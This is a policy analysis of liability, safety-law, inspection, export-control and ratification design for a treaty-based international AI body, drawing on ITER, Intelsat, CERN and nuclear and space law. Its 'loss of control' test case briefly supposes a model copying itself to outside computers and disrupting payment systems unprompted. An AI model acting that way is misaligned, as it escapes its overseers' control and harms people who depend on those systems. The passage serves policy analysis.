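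A state is also responsible if it knowingly helps an organisation commit a breach, or directs or coerces it into one. A government does not become responsible just by voting in council under the treaty's rules, but it could if its officials secretly forced the director to use the model to attack another country's networks. Under the articles, a member also may not use the organisation to avoid its own obligations, for example by having an AI body build a weapon that the member has promised not to build.

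Article 15(5) of the ITER Agreement provides that membership "shall not result in liability" for ITER's acts, omissions or obligations. If compensation for an accident exceeds ITER's annual operating budget and insurance, the members must consult so that ITER can try to raise its overall budget. The council must unanimously approve both the budget increase and the compensation arrangements. Any one of the seven members can therefore prevent ITER from paying in full, and the victims have no claim against that member.

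A clause that limits each member's liability to its agreed contribution makes it easier for finance ministries to support joining. It suits an AI body that only tests other developers' models and has a modest budget. If the body developed frontier models itself, the clause would let member governments share the benefits of a dangerous activity while third parties bore most of the risk.

### Two ways to make members pay

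Article 18 of Intelsat's 1971 operating agreement required its investors, the signatories, to cover losses from legal claims. If a tribunal ordered Intelsat or a signatory to pay a claim arising from Intelsat's activities, or the Board of Governors agreed to a settlement, the signatories paid whatever insurance did not cover. They paid in proportion to their investment shares, even if this took them past the ceiling on capital. A signatory that faced such a claim had to tell Intelsat promptly and let it advise on the defence or run it.

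The signatories paid Intelsat, not the injured party, so the rule did not give outsiders a direct claim against them. Their shares were measured on the day Intelsat's payment fell due, so a country whose use had grown since the accident would pay more than it would have at the time. This is a poor fit for AI, because harm may emerge years after a model's release. A signatory that left still owed its share of non-contractual obligations arising from earlier acts, unless the board excused it. An AI treaty should keep this rule for departing members, but fix the shares at the time the body released or lost the model.

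The *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) protects outsiders better. A state that launches an object is "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, whether or not it was careless, and the convention sets no cap on compensation. States that launch an object together are jointly and severally liable, so the injured state can claim the whole sum from any of them. The country that provides the launch site counts as a participant.

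Article XXII of the 1972 Space Liability Convention extends the convention's rules to international organisations that accept them, provided that most of their members are parties to both the convention and the Outer Space Treaty. The injured state must first claim from the organisation. If the organisation has not paid an agreed or determined sum within six months, the state can claim the full sum from any member that is a party to the convention.

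Only states can bring claims under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, so an injured person needs a state to act for them. If talks fail, a three-member commission decides, but its award is binding only if both sides have agreed that it will be. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. The convention also excludes damage to a launching state's own nationals. An AI treaty could not copy that exclusion, because the members' citizens would probably be the model's main users and among the people it was most likely to harm.

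Suppose an AI body causes $10 billion in damage and has $2 billion in assets it can spend. Its three members have shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

| Design | Body pays | 50% member | 30% member | 20% member | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No member liability, as at ITER | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Proportional sharing, as at Intelsat | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Joint liability, as in space law | 2 | up to 8 | up to 8 | up to 8 | 0, if any member can pay |

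Joint liability and proportional sharing differ mainly in who bears the loss when a member does not pay. Under joint liability, the victims might collect all 8 billion from the smallest member, which could then ask the others for their shares of 4 billion and 2.4 billion. If the largest member refused, the smallest would be left paying 5.6 billion, three and a half times its own share of 1.6 billion. Under proportional sharing, the same refusal would leave the victims 4 billion short.

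Small countries are unlikely to sign a treaty that could make them liable for the full amount. The founders could cap each member's liability at twice its share, which here would be 8, 4.8 and 3.2 billion. If the largest member refused to pay, the other two could still cover the full 8 billion. If the two larger members both refused, the victims would get only 3.2 billion from the third.

### Claims among members

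Members can also harm one another. A fault in one country's data centre might ruin a training run that the others paid for, and lawsuits between governments could then damage the partnership more than the fault did.

The Space Station partners gave up most such claims in advance in Article 16 of their agreement, reproduced in JAXA's *Cross-Waiver of Liability*. Each partner promises not to sue the others, their contractors, their customers or any of their employees for damage from station activities. The waiver applies only if both the person or thing that caused the damage and the one that suffered it were involved in those activities. It covers lost profits and broken equipment, whether the claim is an ordinary lawsuit or falls under the space liability convention. Each partner must also put matching waivers in its contracts, so that a supplier cannot bring a claim that its government gave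 up.

Despite the waiver, injured people, the families of the dead and anyone harmed by wilful misconduct can still sue. The waiver also does not cover intellectual property claims or claims between a partner and its own contractors. If a partner fails to pass the waiver on to a contractor, the other partners can claim for the resulting damage.

An AI treaty could use most of this text. The waiver would cover a wasted training run or a damaged chip, and each member would insure its own property. If a member's spies copied the weights, the exceptions for wilful misconduct and intellectual property would still let the other members bring claims. But if a host left a door unlocked and a criminal stole the weights, the waiver would block their claims against the host. The drafters should add an exception for serious breaches of the security rules. Otherwise, a careless host would lose only its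 own share of the model's value.

Intelsat had a narrower waiver, under which it and its signatories could not claim compensation from each other when a telecommunications service was late, faulty or unavailable. An AI body will need a similar waiver for interruptions, especially if it wants its director to be able to shut down a dangerous model quickly. A director who expects every bank that uses the model to demand compensation may wait too long to shut it down.

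### How nuclear liability works

Nuclear law, which covers an industry where accidents are rare but can be enormous, makes the plant's operator strictly liable. International conventions also channel claims to the operator, so injured people cannot sue the company that made a faulty valve. They have one defendant to find, and suppliers do not each need insurance against the same disaster. In exchange, many countries cap the operator's liability, and most require insurance or other financial security. Governments often add public money above that level.

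The figures below are the current ones for power reactors, from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators’ Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026).

| Country | Operator's liability | Required financial security | Public money beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | €700 million | €700 million | State funds up to a total of €1.2 billion, then €300 million from a group of states |
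| United Kingdom | €1.1 billion in 2026, rising to €1.2 billion | Same as liability | As in France, plus a second international fund |
| Germany | Unlimited | €2.5 billion | Up to €2.5 billion, then €300 million from the same group of states |
| Japan | Unlimited | ¥120 billion | An amount set by parliament, plus an international fund |
| United States | $15.35 billion, plus a possible surcharge | $500 million of insurance, then payments from all large reactors | Congress may add more, plus an international fund |
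| China (entry from 2011) | 300 million yuan | 300 million yuan | 800 million yuan, or more with government approval |

Britain gained a second fund on 1 January 2026, when it joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, under which governments pool money for victims (UK government, 2026).

The American nuclear liability system began with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Congress wanted to make money available for the public and remove a barrier to private investment. Under the present arrangement, described in the commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, operators contribute up to about $158 million for every reactor in the country, wherever the accident happened. After a $3 billion accident, the insurer would pay $500 million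 and operators would pay about $26 million for each of the 95 reactors in the pool. With a further surcharge of 5 per cent, the pool can provide more than $16 billion.

This pool depends on many operators with similar plants, so an AI body would have trouble copying it. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. If the treaty gave the body a monopoly, there would be no other operators, and its member governments would have to take their place.

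Two nuclear accidents required very different amounts of compensation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half the $140 million of insurance then available. The 2011 Fukushima disaster led to more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over eighty times the security that Japan now requires for a large reactor. The operator had unlimited liability, but it could pay only because the Japanese state lent it the money.

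American law also covers nuclear work done for the Department of Energy, much of it by contractors. The department indemnifies anyone legally liable for an accident, up to $16.59 billion inside the United States but only $2 billion outside it. An AI body could indemnify its contractors in the same way, but it should not set a lower limit for accidents abroad, since a model can do as much harm there as at home.

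### Three tests: theft, misuse and loss of control

Suppose thieves copy the weights of the body's model, remove its safeguards and use it to shut down hospitals in a non-member country. Under ITER's wording, a court might decide that the thieves caused the damage and that the body owed nothing. Intelsat's rule would share the cost among the members, but only after a tribunal had found the body liable or the board had settled. A cross-waiver would not bind the hospitals, because they never joined the project.

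Strict liability modelled on space law would work best, provided that the treaty rules out theft as a defence. Joint liability would also give every member a reason to care about the weakest site, since any member might have to pay for a failure there. Nuclear liability rules can cover crime too, as Price-Anderson insurance does for incidents caused by theft or sabotage. But the nuclear conventions exempt damage directly due to armed conflict, and if a hostile army stole the body's AI model, the body would probably try to use that exemption.

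It is also hard to decide when liability should end. The revised nuclear conventions generally end claims for death and injury after thirty years and other claims after ten, but a copied model might circulate indefinitely. The body's liability for a stolen copy could end once models of equal ability are freely available, because the theft would then give criminals nothing they could not get elsewhere.

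A licensee might sell the model as a medical adviser against the body's advice, and patients might die. If the treaty channelled all liability to the body, the licensee would keep the profit and escape the claims. Channelling liability to the operator of a nuclear plant makes sense because the operator, not the valve maker, controls the plant. With AI, the licensee may control the use that does the harm.

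The treaty could channel liability to the body only for catastrophic harm, above a stated amount, and leave smaller cases to ordinary law. Even in a catastrophe, the body should be able to recover what it pays from a licensee that broke the terms of its licence or meant to cause harm. The nuclear conventions allow operators to recover from a person if that person intended the damage or if a contract provides for it. Contractors that train the model should be treated the same way, so that outsiders claim from the body, which can then recover from a contractor that was reckless.

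ITER's rule would leave the patients with whatever the company and the body could pay. Intelsat's loss-sharing rule covers activities "conducted or authorized" by the organisation, so a drafter who copied it into an AI treaty might unintentionally make every government contribute to a loss caused by one licensee. Joint liability would make this worse, since one small member might have to pay first. A cross-waiver that covered customers would stop the licensee from suing the body or its contractors, but the patients could still bring their own injury claims.

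**Loss of control.** In this scenario, the model copies itself to outside computers and disrupts payment systems in several countries without being told to. The injured people may be unable to prove fault, because the body may have followed every precaution known at the time. They would then often recover nothing under ITER's clause, and there would be no award to share under Intelsat's rule. Under strict liability, claimants need not prove fault, but they must still show that this particular model caused the damage. The body has the logs, so the treaty should require it to preserve them and let the tribunal presume causation if they are missing.

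The revised nuclear conventions also cover the cost of reasonable measures to prevent or reduce damage. An AI treaty should do the same, so a country that shuts down its own data centres to contain the model can recover its losses. The cross-waiver would block that claim for a member whose centres were part of the project, unless the drafters made an exception.

Proportional sharing works well for a bad but limited incident. In a very large disaster, the damage could exceed what even governments can pay, and members might be victims themselves. No liability rule can fully compensate people for harm on that scale. The rule would be useful mainly before a disaster, if the prospect of paying made members insist on more caution.

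### Liability and insurance proposals for AI

Several recent proposals would apply ideas from nuclear liability law to AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a model bill published in July 2026, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that a single failure could cause more harm than any victim, insurer or company using the model could absorb. It compares frontier models to activities the law already treats as abnormally dangerous. Other advocates would follow nuclear law more closely by making only the developer strictly liable, capping that liability and requiring insurance.

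Insurance is the hard part of allocating liability. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies and lack data on how often losses happen and how large they are. A nuclear site can buy $500 million of cover for about $1.1 million a year because insurers have decades of experience with reactors, but nobody has comparable experience with frontier models.

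CSIS wants Congress to prepare and phase in a federal backstop, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, for losses that hit many policyholders at once. It also wants governments to license independent organisations to verify developers' safety. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, also proposes public backing so that victims are compensated while the technology is still changing.

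AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising money from investors instead, through catastrophe bonds. Buyers of these bonds earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens, and that money then goes towards the losses. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes. The article argues that they could also push developers to adopt tougher safety standards, presumably because a riskier developer would have to offer investors more interest. An AI body could issue them too, but investors would need a clear definition of the disaster and enough access to judge its likelihood, and a secretive project might refuse that access.

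In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state policy report, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance without liability will probably not work. A company that does not expect to pay for harm has little reason to buy cover or to let an insurer inspect it. The warning applies even more to an AI body with ITER's protections, because compulsory insurance would have very little to cover if the body's immunity kept claims out of court and its members owed nothing.

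The European Union has moved away from special liability rules for AI. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove a developer's fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

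The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, still covers some harm caused by AI systems. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. The directive no longer lets countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Businesses cannot claim under it for their own losses, so the owner of a factory forced to shut down would have to rely on other law.

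The directive excludes nuclear accidents already covered by ratified international conventions, but it has no similar exception for AI. If a treaty with European members channelled all claims to an AI body, a European company that built the body's model into its own product could still face claims under the directive. To prevent this, the EU would have to add an exception, and it could reasonably demand that the treaty protect victims at least as well as the directive does.

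### Should the treaty cap liability?

A cap would make the treaty easier to ratify, since few parliaments will approve unlimited liability. Insurers also cannot sell unlimited cover. Congress accepted a cap in 1957 partly because private investors would otherwise have stayed out of nuclear power, and governments considering an AI body would have the same worry. A cap can also be a fair exchange for strict liability, because victims give up the chance of a very large award but get quicker, more certain payment without having to prove fault.

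However, a liability cap subsidizes the body at victims' expense. If the body's liability stops at 5 billion dollars, it has no financial reason to prevent damage above that amount, and the victims pay for the rest. They may live in countries that had no vote on the project. A nuclear accident has physical limits that engineers can roughly estimate, but nobody knows the upper limit of the harm from a model that can copy itself, so any cap in an AI treaty would be a political choice.

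Caps also go out of date. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that the American total changes with the number of reactors and the insurance available, and is adjusted for inflation every five years. Payments above it require congressional approval. China's limit in the OECD agency's table is worth only about $40 million. An AI body that doubled its computing power every year would outgrow a fixed sum much sooner than a power station would, so its cap should rise with its spending or computing capacity.

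Even without a cap on its liability, an AI body with 2 billion dollars and no support from its members would leave 8 billion unpaid in the example above. Germany and Japan have a better approach, which combines unlimited liability with a fixed amount of guaranteed money. The AI body would owe the full damage, and its members would guarantee payment up to a ceiling that their parliaments could approve. With a ceiling of 5 billion, the three members would pay 2.5, 1.5 and 1 billion. The body would still owe the victims 3 billion, which it would have to pay from later income.

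The members' money should be available automatically, because if payment required a unanimous vote after a disaster, any one member could block it. For harm beyond the ceiling, the council could raise more by majority vote, with members contributing in the same shares. The founders could also remove the ceiling for a member that had deliberately broken the safety or custody rules.

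## Deciding which safety and export laws apply

Founders can make an AI body obey the safety law of the state where it works, let it write its own safety rules, or combine the two by having the body write rules that its host states approve.

A 1947 agreement lets the United Nations make regulations for its New York headquarters, and American laws that conflict with them do not apply there. This arrangement suits an office building, but the agreement still lets American authorities apply their fire regulations.

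An organisation with immunity from national courts usually still has to respect local law, but nobody can force it to. If the treaty grants immunity, it therefore also has to settle who may inspect the body and who may order it to stop.

### ITER as a French nuclear operator

Article 14 of the ITER agreement (as published in the Official Journal of the European Union) requires the organization to observe the law of its host, France, on health and safety, nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, nuclear substances, the environment and "acts of malevolence", such as sabotage. ITER's staff may not take instructions from any government, but that rule is subject to Article 14, so a French safety order binds the director-general.

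France is not a party to ITER's founding treaty, which the ITER Organization says is why it needed a separate headquarters agreement with the French government. *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008), which contains the agreement, reconciles inspection with the immunity of ITER's premises. French authorities and the director-general agree on a programme of inspections, some of them unannounced. For nuclear safety, the agreement initially required five to ten inspections a year. The director-general is considered to have consented to every inspection in the programme. If inspectors find a problem, they can keep returning until both sides agree that ITER has fixed it.

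The same agreement lets France stop the plant. If the two sides disagree about a breach and find no solution within a set time, French authorities can impose protective measures, including suspending operations in an emergency. If the danger is serious and imminent, France can act at once. Either side can take a dispute to arbitration, but the agreement does not suspend a French order in the meantime.

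France authorised the plant by decree in November 2012. A year later the nuclear safety regulator, ASN, attached conditions, including a "hold point" that required ITER to get ASN's consent before it could start assembling the reactor's core. In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, Perrier (2022), ITER's head of safety and quality, called hold points a customary way to check the safety of a nuclear plant as it is actually built.

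### The hold on reactor assembly

ITER applied for consent in February 2021 and expected it a year later. ASN refused on 25 January 2022. Its letter, ASN's *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak* (2022), gave several connected reasons:

- **Radiation.** ITER expected more neutrons than the maximum used in designing the plant. It had not shown that it could limit people's exposure, partly because its calculations did not properly allow for materials becoming radioactive over time.
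- **Weight.** ITER had not finished designing the shielding, which is heavy enough to affect the structure that holds up the reactor. Its model of the building also left out recent design changes and known defects. For example, the concrete base had come away from some of its earthquake bearings.
- **Accidents.** ITER had reported large uncertainties about how much radioactive material an accident could release, and it had not worked out the consequences for its containment systems.
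- **Fit.** The first two sections of the vacuum vessel had the wrong dimensions, so ITER's methods for welding them and checking the welds might not work.

ASN told ITER not to make any hard-to-reverse changes to those sections. It also recommended a thorough design review, with outside experts, before ITER applied again.

The hold was still in place in April 2026, more than four years later. ITER lowered a first section into the reactor pit in May 2022 but removed it for repair in 2023, according to ASN. Work on the core resumed in September 2024, Barabaschi reports. ITER is allowed to place sections in the pit but not to begin assembling the vessel from them. In 2025 ASN merged with IRSN, the state's radiation safety institute, to form ASNR, which expected a new application during 2026.

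The sections needed repair anyway, so the regulator, ASN, did not cause all of this delay. Its refusal stopped ITER from welding the sections together before repairing them, which would probably have made the repairs much harder. Unlike ASN, ITER's managers and members had strong reasons to keep to the schedule.

Host-state law can also fit a new technology badly. French rules classed ITER's vacuum vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, a category that regulators had developed for ordinary fission reactors, as Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) explains. Pressure is a minor load on the vessel compared with electromagnetic forces. ITER asked for an exemption in March 2025 and got it thirteen months later, in ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026). In return, ITER must define its own safety requirements for the vessel and hire an approved outside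 body to check manufacturing and installation. An AI body could need many such exemptions from laws written for commercial chatbots, and could need them much faster.

ITER has also had trouble proving in advance that the plant will be safe for its whole life. It now proposes to make the safety case in stages, using what it learns in each phase to justify the next. ASNR has not yet decided how this would change ITER's conditions. The approach would suit AI, because developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. A regulator could set hold points before a large training run, before staff give the model access to the internet, and before release. Releasing the weights needs the strictest hold point, because nobody can reverse it.

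### CERN's negotiated rules

CERN's accelerators cross the French-Swiss border, and for years France and Switzerland each had their own radiation agreement with the laboratory, so they applied different rules to parts of the same machine. On 15 November 2010, the two countries and CERN signed a single agreement to replace both. It took effect on 16 September 2011, according to the official text, *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010).

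Under the draft that CERN (2010) put to its council, CERN writes the safety rules and submits them to both host countries' regulators. The regulators certify that the rules protect people as well as national law would, taking CERN's operating needs into account. For a new facility, CERN must supply a preliminary safety file at the design stage and a full one before start-up. The three parties meet at least twice a year. The regulators visit the site on agreed dates, and more often if needed, and CERN must respond to their observations.

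CERN keeps much more control than ITER does. IRSN (2024) noted that, because of its international status, CERN is not a licensed French nuclear installation and does not come directly under the French regulator. The agreement preserves each host's right to protect its own security, which may include "requesting" that CERN suspend operations, whereas France can order a suspension at ITER. If CERN and a host cannot settle a dispute about the agreement, it goes to a single arbitrator.

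An AI body with data centres in several countries has CERN's problem on a larger scale, since it cannot train one model under conflicting sets of rules. It could write a single set of rules and ask every host country to certify them. French and Swiss regulators could compare CERN's rules with detailed radiation law, but few countries have comparable law on frontier AI. Certification could therefore mean little unless the treaty sets minimum standards. A new AI body would also lack CERN's long safety record.

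### Whether current AI laws would apply

The European Union's AI Act applies to any "body" that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market, wherever that body is based. It exempts international organisations only when they use AI for police or judicial cooperation with the EU or its members, and only with adequate safeguards, which suggests that it covers them in other cases. The Act would apply to a laboratory that sold European customers access to its models, but not to one that built models solely for research. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model or require it to withdraw the model, though an international body could claim immunity if the Commission tried to collect a fine.

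If the European Union joined the treaty, the treaty could settle the matter within the EU, because agreements the EU concludes take precedence over its ordinary legislation. France and Germany could not do the same by joining on their own, since a new treaty between member states does not release them from EU law. Companies that built products on the body's model would still have their own duties under the Act, and they would need technical information from the body to meet them.

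American states have passed their own laws on frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

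None of these laws was designed for a body that governments own. A body funded by members' contributions could argue that it had no revenue as the New York law uses the term, but one that sold access to its model would have a much weaker argument. Its immunity might also fail, since American courts can hear some claims about an organisation's commercial activities. A treaty that the United States had ratified could override state law if its text, or a federal statute implementing it, was clear.

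Founders could write the main safety duties into the treaty: a public safety framework, incident reports to every member within 72 hours, a yearly outside audit and protection for staff who report dangers. The treaty would then replace the state laws for this one developer. Founders should not simply ask for an exemption, because that would leave the body with fewer safety duties than the companies it competes with. If the treaty borrows ITER's Article 14, it should also list AI safety and cybersecurity by name, because the article's list dates from 2006 and mentions neither.

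Laws will change after the founders sign. Under the rule for the reactor's dismantling fund in ITER's headquarters agreement, France pays any extra cost caused by changes to its own law on dismantling or radioactive waste, and ITER pays if the change comes from international standards. An AI treaty could apply this rule to safety law generally. A host could still tighten its rules, but it would pay for any resulting redesign unless the members had agreed on the new standard.

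### Who inspects, and who can order a halt

The founders can choose among three kinds of outside inspector, or combine them.

| Inspector | Source of its authority | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Host state's regulator | National safety law, which the treaty obliges the body to obey | The regulator, for sites in its own country |
| National AI security institutes | Agreements that give them access to the models | The director or council, on the institutes' advice |
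| Independent inspectorate | The founding treaty | The chief inspector, for every site, if the treaty grants that power |

A host country's regulator already has legal powers, staff and the backing of courts. France's nuclear safety regulator, ASNR, inspected ITER five times in 2025, the minimum set by the headquarters agreement, according to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d’information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026). ASNR concluded that ITER was paying too little attention to the effects of its many technical changes. But most countries have no AI regulator with similar experience, and a regulator in one country cannot stop a copy of the model that is running in another.

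National AI security institutes, such as Britain's, know much more about testing frontier models. They generally work by agreement with developers and cannot order them to stop. Several institutes could test the same model separately, so that one government could not easily hide a bad result. But if the council alone can act on their findings, the governments that paid for the model also decide whether it is too dangerous to use.

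An independent inspectorate could cover every site and apply the same standard. ITER's agreement provides for a more limited version, an independent assessor who examines the organisation's management every two years and has full access to its staff and records. But ITER's council appoints the assessor, decides what the assessor examines and receives the report. An AI inspectorate would need more independence from the council. The treaty could give the inspectorate's head a single long term, guarantee the inspectorate's budget for several years and let it publish its findings, except for details that would help a thief.

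The chief inspector should be able to halt a training run or a release for a limited time, perhaps thirty days, and the council should need a large majority to lift the halt early. Pausing a training run is less disruptive than pausing construction, because engineers can save the run and resume it later. Shutting down a model that hospitals already use is more disruptive, so most hold points should come before release.

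The three kinds of inspector work best together. The institutes would test the model, and the inspectorate would decide whether to call a halt. The host regulator would handle fire, electricity and working conditions, and could stop work at its own site in an emergency.

### Export controls and the body's own members

A country's export laws can keep technology from an international organisation that the country helped to create. Forethought notes that Intelsat struggled to get technical information about American military satellites because of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on arms exports. Intelsat still succeeded because it could buy what it needed for a civilian system, but an AI body could not separate civilian from military technology as easily.

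Basing an AI body in Washington, where Intelsat had its headquarters, would not avoid US export controls today. The ITAR define "foreign person" to include international organisations, so an American company that gives such an organisation controlled technical data is exporting it, even if both are in Washington. The Commerce Department's separate rules on dual-use goods also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. If those rules covered the AI body's weights or training methods, the body might need a licence before a Japanese engineer could work on them in an American data centre.

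In January 2025 the Biden administration announced licence requirements for the weights of the most advanced closed models, and in May the Trump administration said it would scrap them. The United States has controlled chip exports for longer, and those controls can apply to American technology abroad. A body that moved chips from Canada to a member the United States distrusted might therefore need American permission as well as Canadian.

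On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). A June executive order had promised a voluntary system and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic keeps the weights and sells access to its models over a network, so export controls can cut customers off from a model even if they never receive a copy.

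This is strong evidence that one government can cut off access at short notice, but weaker evidence that it could do so to an international organisation, because Anthropic is an American company without immunity or a treaty. Still, an AI body that used an American contractor, cloud provider or data centre would depend on companies that have to obey such orders.

Article 20 of ITER's treaty does not require members to transfer anything that their own export laws forbid. France exempts ITER's official imports and exports from its restrictions, except restrictions that are consistent with the treaty's safety and non-proliferation rules. Article 20 was acceptable for a project whose members mostly deliver finished parts. In an AI treaty, the same clause would let the main chip supplier join, vote and then withhold the chips.

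The founders could instead require each member to issue a standing licence for transfers to approved sites and approved staff, and to give notice before changing it. In return, all members would apply equally strict controls to outsiders. AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, is a recent precedent. The three governments announced it in September 2021, and an exemption from many American arms licences took effect in September 2024, after Congress changed the law. The exemption still excludes a list of sensitive technologies. Since three close allies needed three years, a larger AI body should settle its licences before it orders chips. Forethought lists export controls as one reason to keep membership small.

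### Is a host's power to stop the body a safeguard or a threat?

People who live near a dangerous project have a good claim to a regulator of their own. The members of an AI body would have spent billions on its model and would want to use it, so the council might be slow to admit a problem. At ITER, for example, a national regulator insisted on answers that the project did not yet have. A host government can also act within hours, before a council of twenty governments could meet.

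But France gains little by stopping ITER, and it has no rival machine that would benefit. A state that hosts an AI body might have its own AI companies and armed forces. It could order a halt on safety grounds, then secretly keep using the model while other members could not, or demand more votes in exchange for lifting the order. The June 2026 order shows how quickly members could lose access if the United States did this, though it is not evidence that the United States would.

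Denying the host any legal power would not solve this, because the host could still cut the electricity or send in the police. It would also leave a government facing a real emergency with no lawful way to order a halt. The treaty can instead make that power harder to abuse. A halt should apply to everyone, including the host's own ministries and companies, and inspectors from other members should be able to check that it does. The host should give the inspectorate its evidence within a day or two, and a halt should not weaken the legal protection of the weights.

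The order should also expire after perhaps two weeks unless the inspectorate extends it. ITER can survive a hold of several years because it is meant to run for decades, but an AI body would lose its staff and technical lead during a hold that long. Automatic expiry could let a dangerous model restart while the inspectors were still studying it, so the inspectorate should be able to extend a halt on reasonable suspicion, without first proving the danger.

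## Bringing the treaty into force, changing it and leaving it

These safety and export rules bind no one until the treaty enters into force. After that, members can still try to change the terms, stop paying or leave.

### How many states must ratify

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Time from opening for signature |
|---|---|---|
| CERN, 1953 | Seven states, including Switzerland, with at least 75 per cent of contributions | Fifteen months |
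| Intelsat, 1964 | Any two governments | None: it took effect the same day |
| Intelsat, 1971 | Two-thirds of the members of the 1964 agreement, holding two-thirds of the quotas | Almost eighteen months |
| ITER, 2006 | All seven parties | Eleven months |

ITER's agreement had the strictest rule, requiring approval from every party, but it took less time than CERN's to enter into force because there were only seven parties. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's table of parties, Euratom approved the agreement first, on 5 February 2007, and China ratified it last, on 24 September. It took effect thirty days later. Any of the seven could have delayed it indefinitely, and the drafters' only precaution was to provide for a meeting of the signatories if it had not entered into force after a year.

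Intelsat's 1971 agreement almost failed to enter into force. Article XX of the United Nations text set a deadline of eighteen months after the agreement opened for signature, which fell on 20 February 1973. The last ratifications it needed arrived in mid-December 1972, and after a compulsory sixty-day wait it took effect on 12 February, eight days before the deadline. The United States held more than half the quotas, so the other states could not have brought the agreement into force without it.

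Before it enters into force, an AI treaty could require ratification by a few named essential members, such as the host states and the main chip suppliers, and by perhaps two-thirds of the rest. A promise not to train frontier models outside the joint body needs a stricter condition. It could take effect only once every state with a frontier developer has joined, because no government will want to stop its own companies while a rival has yet to ratify.

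### Starting work before ratification

ITER's parties signed the treaty and a separate arrangement to apply it provisionally on the same day. Under the text reproduced by Lexaris (2006), the arrangement took effect on signature. Each party promised to follow the treaty as far as its own laws allowed and could leave on 120 days' notice. An interim council met straight after the ceremony, according to *Nations Sign Nuclear Fusion Reactor Pact* (2006).

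The provisional organisation also needed legal capacity in Europe. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) let it hire staff, buy property and apply for licences, and required it to obey French safety law. The permanent organisation took over its contracts and debts, so suppliers did not have to sign again.

Intelsat had less need to start early, because the 1964 agreement remained in force until the new one replaced it. It used provisional application to keep members that were slow to ratify. West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had not ratified by February 1973, but they could take part provisionally for up to two years. Iceland ratified on 7 February 1975, five days before its provisional period ended.

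During a provisional phase, an AI body could hire staff, prepare sites and order chips. It should not yet train a frontier model or share secret methods, because a signatory could leave four months later with everything it had learned. If the founders have to exchange secrets early, they need a binding security agreement first, like the one Urenco's founders brought into force in 1970.

### How the United States joins

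The American president can make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present approve. The president can also conclude an executive agreement, either alone or with authority from an ordinary statute. Both Intelsat and ITER rested on statutes. *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System* (Rein and Frank, 1989) explains that the 1962 satellite act authorised the Intelsat agreements and that American law normally gives such agreements the full force of a treaty.

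Congress authorised American participation in ITER in 2005, during the negotiations, and set terms in the statute. The agreement had to define the American contribution and protect the United States from cost overruns on other countries' components (U.S. Code, 2014). American companies had to make at least a proportionate share of the high-technology parts. Congress also barred spending on construction until 120 days after it received the negotiated text. Negotiators initialled the text in May 2006 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2006) and signed it that November.

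A statute would suit an AI body too, because Congress would have to approve the funding in any case and would probably have to change export and immunity law. But the conditions Congress set could damage the body's design. The ITER statute required "full access to all data generated by the ITER". The same words in a statute for an AI body could be read as requiring a copy of the model weights.

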